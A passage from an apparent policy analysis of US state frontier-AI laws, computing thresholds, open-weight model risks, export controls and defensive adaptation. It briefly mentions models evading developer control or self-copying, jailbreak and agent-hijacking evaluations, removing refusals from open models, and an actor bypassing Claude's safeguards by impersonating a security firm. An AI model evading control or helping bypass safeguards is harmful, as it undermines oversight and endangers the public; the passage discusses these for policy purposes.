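The laws cover biological misuse and loss of control better than they cover criminals who use AI as a tool, because of how they define catastrophic risk. A single incident must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with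 no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A billion-dollar cyberattack that a person closely directed would therefore fall outside the definition.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. A version of the bill from before final passage gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. This would improve on voluntary access, under which Anthropic was free to turn down some of METR's requests for data. But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and its own plan, so a company could pass by following a weak plan. Open-weight models may also match a frontier model before the next yearly audit.

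A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, so the laws probably depend more on publicity and on companies' reluctance to be caught breaking public promises than on fines.

### Published weights and later changes

The American laws define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. A large developer that publishes weights must therefore also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. None of these laws forbids publishing the weights, even if the assessment is alarming, but a developer could still break the law by publishing weights that its safety plan said it would withhold.

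A developer also cannot excuse a release by saying that another company's model already provides the same dangerous information. The laws exempt information only if it is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This in effect fixes the baseline for marginal risk as the internet without AI.

On the most natural reading of California's and New York's definitions, a firm that fine-tunes another company's published model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further. Bullock and colleagues report that its final version covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. That would still have exempted the cheap alterations that remove a model's refusals. Under the European Commission's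 guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as the developer of a new one if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

### Federal proposals

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would put the same definition of a frontier model into federal law, according to Maldonado. The congressional bill mentioned earlier, which would require reports on internal use, would give the federal government information that California already collects. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could weaken these duties as well as extend them.

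In July 2026 the White House was reviewing a stronger proposal, which would create a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Under the design in Thomas (2026), *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, membership would be compulsory for anyone with a model above 10^26 operations, and the government could veto the body's rules. A model would have to pass safety tests even if the developer intended to use it only internally. The state laws, by contrast, leave the developer to decide whether its own model is safe enough.

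The federal government has also acted without a new law. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Anthropic could disable the model only because it was closed.

### Seven cases

The table shows how the laws apply to seven situations from the preceding sections, assuming that the frontier models exceed the computing threshold, the laboratories exceed the revenue threshold, and the New York and Illinois laws are already in effect.

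| Case | Does a duty apply? | On whom? | What could it prevent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory uses an unreleased model internally | Yes | The laboratory | Careless internal use, if the laboratory's assessment finds the danger |
| A Chinese company publishes a model near the frontier | In principle, where the model is available | The Chinese company | Very little once people have copies |
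| A small firm alters an open model | Usually not | Nobody | Nothing |
| An individual runs an open model | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| An outside evaluator has access to a frontier model | Only indirectly | The developer that gave access | Some accidents, through conditions on access |
| Somebody steals a model's weights | Yes before the theft, and afterwards mainly if someone is hurt | The developer | Some thefts, but not what a successful thief does next |
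| A government directs a laboratory | Only in part | The laboratory | Little, because lawful federal activity is exempt |

The laws work best for American laboratories, where the company that has the duty also trained the model and can switch it off. They work least well against individuals using open models, who may be committing a crime but have no duty that would alert anyone to the danger beforehand.

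New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If somebody in Manhattan ran Kimi K3, Moonshot might have duties under the act. But New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets there, and even if it succeeded, the model's files would remain on other people's computers. If Moonshot used an unreleased model only in China, the act would not apply. The laws therefore fail to reach misalignment inside a Chinese laboratory for much the same reason that they fail to reach misuse of Chinese open models.

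Giving outsiders access to a model for evaluation does not count as deployment. This is sensible because a developer would otherwise have to publish a report about the model before outsiders could help test it. But the evaluator has no duty to write a safety plan or secure its machines. If a model escaped from an evaluator's badly configured server and caused deaths, the developer would have to report the incident, so it has a reason to set strict conditions for access, though the laws do not specify any.

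The exemption for lawful federal activity greatly weakens the law when a government directs a laboratory. California's statute also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An illegal seizure of power would not be exempt, but it might not count as a catastrophic risk, because people would be directing the AI systems. A secretly loyal model might count as one because it would evade the control of the army using it. California's whistleblower rules could be more useful here. They protect employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, even if their own chief executive created it.

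### Efficient models below the threshold

The computing threshold can miss dangerous models because a developer can raise capability without much more training computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little computation for SB 1047 to have covered it. Some models also improve when given more time on each question, which a measure of training computation does not count. Epoch AI's comparison of Grok 4 and Qwen3 suggests that two models with similar scores can differ a hundredfold in training computation.

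The gap grows as algorithms improve. Suppose some dangerous capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations today, and the compute needed halves every nine months, as it once did for image recognition. After 18 months, a developer could reach the same capability with 10^26 operations and fall outside the law.

The same threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado writes that Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will be well behind the frontier. A fixed number of operations therefore matches neither kind of threshold for danger. It does not rise with the best models or mark a fixed level of capability, since the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year.

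Toner and Fist recognised that "frontier" could mean either the most advanced current models or any model above a set level of risk. They preferred the first meaning because they wanted governments to learn about models that went beyond what was already known. That is reasonable if the capability level at which models become dangerous rises as the frontier advances. If that level is fixed, a law that covers only the most advanced models stops covering dangerous ones just as more people become able to build them.

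Developers could also try to evade a computing threshold. Toner and Fist compare such a threshold to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could similarly try to stay under the threshold by arguing about what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether the total should include failed training runs or the computation that produced artificial training data.

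Computing thresholds do have practical advantages. Bullock and colleagues point out that regulators can measure and verify computation fairly easily, and that developers can estimate it before training starts. A developer often cannot know a model's capabilities until much later. The best design may therefore be a computing threshold and a power to designate other models, as in the European Union. An early version of SB 1047 instead added a performance test, which also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

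Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover all of a large developer's models, including the small ones. A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but courts already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. The trigger would still miss a separate company that spent $100 million copying the leaders' work. California's legislature acknowledged this weakness in its own law, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

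### Borders and unregulated rivals

An American law can do little about a laboratory in another country. Thomas thinks regulation could still reach most business use of foreign models, because businesses usually buy access through cloud companies that operate in the United States. It would reach fewer individuals, and a determined person could get around any block. His proposals for the companies that host models belong with the measures in "Policies for capabilities that are already widely available". They would not affect a model that a foreign developer uses internally.

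For misalignment, the value of a national law depends on where the leading laboratories are. A law that covers all the American developers would address most of the risk while they hold the lead, and less of it if Chinese developers caught up. Thomas describes a more lasting solution from Google, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises other countries' approvals. This would require governments to trust one another's tests.

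Critics also fear that rules for the leaders will help rivals that the rules don't cover. If a law delayed every American release by a month and did not affect followers, a six-month lag would shrink to five months. The followers would reach each dangerous capability on the same date as before, but everyone else would have one month less warning. This effect would be smaller for followers that rely on distilling released models.

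The current laws are unlikely to cause much delay. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, and OpenAI's support suggests that it can accept the requirements. Thomas proposes compulsory testing before internal use, which could cause much longer delays. The benefits might justify them, but anyone estimating those benefits has to account for any risk that moves to less careful developers abroad.

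David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, by contrast, assumes that regulation protects the leaders from competition. A law that applies only to the largest companies would do this poorly, because new competitors are exempt until they become large themselves. The danger of capture is greater in Thomas's scheme, where the companies would help write the rules. He warns that they would have an interest in setting the membership threshold to suit themselves, so he would have the government supervisor set it. Independent members would also outnumber the industry's representatives on the board.

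### Whether laws about use would fit misuse better

A law governing conduct seems the natural remedy for misuse. It would apply equally to someone using Claude and someone using an altered copy of GLM-5.2. It would need no computing threshold and wouldn't become outdated as training became cheaper. Many of the worst acts are already illegal.

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that laws about use can be more burdensome than laws about developers, because they apply to many more people. Their main example is House Bill 1709, which the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement.

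This example is weak evidence against a law on catastrophic misuse. The Texas bill mainly concerned discrimination, which can occur in millions of ordinary decisions, while very few people have reason to ask a model for help making a pathogen more transmissible. A narrow prohibition would therefore burden hardly anyone. But it would work mainly by threatening punishment after the act. That may deter a criminal who hopes to enjoy the proceeds, but it is unlikely to stop someone prepared to die in an attack. States can also protect the hackers they sponsor from foreign courts.

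Laws about use and laws about developers can also work together. Maldonado recommends keeping frontier rules for exceptional dangers and addressing harms such as discrimination through separate laws about how people use AI. That division leaves out people who could use a model behind the frontier to cause a catastrophe, because frontier rules do not cover the model and a law about use may apply only after the attack.

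Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. A second set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms were building them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt these would work without close cooperation between governments. They most clearly support a massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

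## Policies for capabilities that are already widely available

Making infrastructure harder to attack takes time, and defenders have only until open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with the leading ones. If a frontier developer finds a dangerous capability in its own model and warns utilities, software suppliers and health services, they can start preparing before that capability is widely available.

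Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into AI. Toner agrees that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic, but she thinks trying to deny access indefinitely would fail because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls so quickly. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

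Even nuclear controls have required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Governments could enforce those controls to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. A published AI model has no such bottleneck because it is a set of files.

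Toner proposes adaptation instead. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Toner counts the buffer, the time available to adapt, from the first clear forecast of a capability, so it can begin before the leading developers have that capability. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. Better forecasts would lengthen the buffer. So would short delays in publishing new capabilities, which Toner supports.

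She doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. If AI advances very fast, several new threats could arrive together, and a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also leaves loss of control out of the argument, because societies have long dealt with people misusing dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than they are. Some of the same preparation would help against a system that copies itself from server to server.

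### What fits into four to seven months

Suppose that a clear forecast comes *f* months before the leaders have a capability, that open models follow *k* months after the leaders, and that the warning takes *a* months to reach the people who have to act. They then have

*f* + *k* − *a*

months to prepare. With AISI's lag of four to seven months for cyberattacks, no advance forecast and a delay of two months, that leaves two to five.

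For much software this is enough, but customers install fixes at very different speeds. If half of the machines still at risk install a fix each month, 94 per cent are safe after four months and 99 per cent after seven. If it takes six months for half of them to install it, only 37 per cent are safe after four months and 55 per cent after seven. These rates are invented, but the first is closer to that of a browser that updates itself, and the second to that of industrial equipment that its owner has to shut down first. Even at the faster rate, more than 60,000 out of a million machines are still exposed after four months. This is less of a concern if an attacker has to hit most of the machines at once to cause a catastrophe than if hitting one water utility is enough.

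The lag is little help when the attacker starts from the fix itself, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms before shipping. A willing supplier could probably start this within a few months. Requiring every supplier to do it takes a law, which is slower to put in place and easier to undo. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. A law can take longer than the lag to come into force, as with the RAISE Act, so a government that waits for a laboratory's warning before drafting screening rules will probably finish too late.

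Seven months is too short for a vaccine, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, which Amodei cites in his July post for Anthropic. Regulators authorised the first widely used Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and producing and delivering billions of doses took much longer. Work on a vaccine for a new virus also can't begin until someone identifies the virus, which may be after the attack.

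Preparations that work against many pathogens can begin earlier. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and building the capacity to scale up vaccine production quickly. She offers these as examples, since she isn't a biosecurity expert. All of them take time, so they have to start well before a model reaches the dangerous level.

The table lists measures that could lengthen the buffer or reduce the harm after it ends.

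| Measure | Whom it binds | Risk it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers the law can reach | Misuse, and misalignment that tests can detect |
| Graded release | Developers that would otherwise publish weights | Misuse |
| Filtered training data and tamper-resistant safeguards | Developers of open models | Misuse of open models, especially in biology |
| Chip export controls | Chip sellers and data centres | Rival states and trailing developers reaching the frontier |
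| Limits on distillation | Customers of closed models | Fast copying by followers |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Cloud companies | Misuse and runaway systems on rented machines |
| DNA screening | DNA suppliers | Biological attacks, whichever model helped |
| Early access for defenders | Nobody, unless a law requires developers to offer it | Mostly cyberattacks |

### Testing and graded release

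Testing a model before its weights are published can prevent more than any later measure, because one company still has the only copy. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on passing such tests.

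The American government's scheme is much weaker. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that reviews will be ineffective unless the government also bans the models that fail. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's reply that published weights spread around the world in minutes. This is a strong objection to banning a model after publication. Testing the model before publication avoids the problem, but only if the law can be enforced against the developer.

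Most of the strongest open models come from China, so the Chinese government has the most power over their release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi called in a July speech for both encouraging openness and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two, though some observers concluded from Xi's call for openness that China would keep publishing whatever the risk. After China proposed its own export controls on AI in October, Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, wrote that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. Amodei thinks China might agree to some testing, because an engineered pandemic would harm China too.

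A developer whose model does badly on these tests can offer limited access instead of publishing it or keeping it entirely private. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a graded system in which most models stay fully open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer would let only researchers with verified credentials download it, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could run experiments with the model in a sandbox, without obtaining the weights.

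Checked downloads carry a serious risk of leaks. If 200 researchers have the weights and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing them to a thief or posting them online, the chance of at least one leak is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99^200). A single leak has nearly the same effect as open publication. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that licences don't solve this, since people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited. A sandbox avoids the problem because the weights never leave the developer, but somebody has to pay to run it.

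Graded release also fails if another developer publishes an equivalent model. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* therefore recommends that government testing institutes agree on common thresholds. It also acknowledges that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

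### Safeguards inside the weights

Refusal training fails in open models because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and anyone who removes the refusals can use it. A developer could instead filter the most dangerous material out of its training data, or try to remove the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning.

Both methods suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on making particular pathogens more transmissible and still have a model that is good at most of biology. But finding software flaws takes mostly the same skills as programming well, so removing those skills would make the model much less useful for programming. A filter can also miss papers, and a user can restore the ones it removed by training the model on them or pasting them into a request. The user has to know which papers matter, though, which is harder for a novice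 than for an expert.

Tamper resistance aims to stop such retraining. *Beyond the Binary* describes one method, TAR, that adds protective layers designed to survive attempts to remove them, and another, Deep-Lock, that encrypts parameters so that only someone with a key can modify the model. Such a method would remove most of the added risk, even if it could be broken, as long as breaking it were harder than obtaining the same ability elsewhere. But anyone who wants to break the protection can work on a private copy for as long as they like.

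The paper described all these techniques as early-stage in July 2025 and expressed uncertainty about whether unlearning could withstand determined retraining. A year later, Amodei still described research on safer open models only as promising, including work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules. The thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face suggest that developers have not yet protected the open models people use.

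Even ordinary safeguards vary a great deal between developers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 evaluation in which CAISI used common jailbreaks on several models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The evaluation also tested hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions for an agent to follow. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted it at least as well as every DeepSeek model. So an open model can protect its user from outsiders fairly well, though a user who alters the model can still misuse it to harm others.

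### Chips and copied answers

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries, especially Southeast Asian ones. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres have to check who owns their customers, and the rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes.

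The limit is 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip rates just under 16,000 units, so the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. The rule therefore applies to companies training large models, while somebody running K3 on the 64 chips in Mozilla's configuration is far below the limit. This agrees with Toner's view that chip controls are useless for stopping people from putting eight processors in a basement, but realistic for limiting who can build the clusters that train frontier models.

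Early reports suggest that the rule is slowing training. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases might grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. But the founder of a Chinese education company says in The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) that firms building AI into their products have barely been affected.

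A longer gap between releases lengthens the buffer. If an open model is two months behind at release and its successor arrives six months later, the lag over that period averages five months, or eight months if the successor takes a year. This assumes that no other open developer fills the gap, but Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the American lead to widen at first but thinks that moving to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to such controls later.

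Chip controls also fail when nobody enforces them. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that the bureau in charge had stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on global chip access without publishing a replacement, which may have let chips reach Chinese companies abroad. Amodei says chip smuggling is rampant.

Limits on distillation work faster than limits on computing power. Chan says distillation limits mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller releases between flagship models, while computing limits affect the large pre-training runs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now restricts users from editing a conversation's history, a technique for extracting a model's reasoning. In June, OpenAI suspended accounts linked to Alibaba. But companies struggle to identify their customers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls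 are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes how OpenAI and Google supplied services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal because the restrictions on the parent companies did not extend to their subsidiaries.

None of these controls can recall a published model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A developer can still switch off a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare points out that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next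 day. An order to Z.ai a week later would not have affected the copies people had already made. The Biden administration's controls on exporting weights covered only closed models, and an essay in Just Security argues that extending such controls to open ones would be porous and ineffective.

### Hosts and DNA suppliers

People who don't own suitable hardware have to rent it, which gives cloud companies a chance to notice misuse. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Liability would give a host a strong reason to check its customers and filter their requests, but the host might also drop the models to avoid it.

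Checks on cloud customers are also one of the few measures here that could stop a misaligned system from running outside a laboratory, because it would be harder for the system to rent computing power from a host that asks for identification. But the checks in the November rule target Chinese companies using hundreds of chips, so they would miss a criminal or a runaway agent using one server. Hosts in other countries may not check at all, and nobody checks the owner of a private machine. There is little evidence yet of how much misuse such checks would prevent.

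DNA screening works regardless of which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all, while a developer's safeguards protect only against people using that developer's model. In the formula for how many attackers a model adds, screening reduces *m*, the share of would-be attackers who can get the materials they need. If a model increases the number of people with enough skill tenfold and screening cuts *m* to a tenth, the number of capable attackers stays about the same.

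The laboratory trial with novices indirectly supports this approach. Participants struggled even though the researchers gave them a laboratory and materials, so physical obstacles still matter. But the trial did not test screening, which an attacker could evade by finding a supplier that doesn't screen or by splitting an order among several companies so that no piece looks dangerous. Screening against a list of known pathogens would also miss a novel one, and it would not stop attacks that use poisons or computers.

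### Giving defenders the best models first

The lag is most useful if defenders can use the leaders' models before attackers have anything as good. A software company could search its own products for flaws during those months. Toner also wants developers of security software to build the new capabilities into products that people already use, which would help small utilities that have no staff to run an advanced model.

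Without early access of this kind, Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 in July when a closed model's safeguards blocked its investigation. The Indian Express reported that security researchers had already complained that the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 stopped legitimate defensive work. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being well behind the frontier.

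A closed developer could register defenders in advance and give them a version with fewer restrictions. It would have to check them carefully, since GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company. Registration also leaves the choice of defenders to the developer and its government. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that after the June order, Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. A French hospital facing the same attackers could not use Mythos 5. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Open models cannot be turned off this way, which is part of their appeal to defenders abroad.

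### The dispute over Chinese open models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that American officials considered in 2025, including the order on hosting. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence, and drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. Security officials considered an advisory discouraging companies from using the models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped all four measures. Some of those colleagues have since left the government, and the release of Kimi K3 in July revived the idea of a ban.

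David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months these laboratories or their allies proposed banning open models, but did not name the laboratories. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

Amodei proposes three alternatives: stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and the mandatory tests described above. He considers chip controls the most direct defence against an authoritarian government with superior AI, and thinks they would also slow the training of dangerous models where American law doesn't apply. Chip controls and action against distillation would help Anthropic commercially by slowing its competitors, though that doesn't make them bad policy. Mandatory tests deal most directly with misuse by small groups,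 but he says they would have to be global to work.

Many supporters of restrictions worry instead about the danger to Americans who use Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which mentioning subjects such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws, even when the subject was irrelevant to the task. The institute also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden backdoor in any model. A ban on official use would reduce these dangers, but it would not stop attackers from using the same models.

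In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a joint investigation. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at a cost of billions. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

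The committees and the Manhattan Institute also want more American open models. Leading American labs have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. The institute would grant that protection only to labs that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. Hedlin argues that the United States could then develop better safeguards for open models and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

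These plans could make the average open model safer, because many users would choose an American model with better safeguards if it were equally good and cheap. They would do little to stop attackers, who could keep using whichever model was easiest to alter. They could also shorten the buffer. An American model that only matches the best Chinese one adds little risk, but one that is clearly better, enough to win over the Chinese model's customers, also gives attackers new capabilities. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

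The US government has so far taken only limited measures. In October it made public an order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. On 19 November CNA's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that officials were discussing a rule to require companies to disclose which Chinese models they used, but had not restricted or punished the Chinese developers. The new chip rule is the measure most likely to affect those developers soon. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some data centres already serving them must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.
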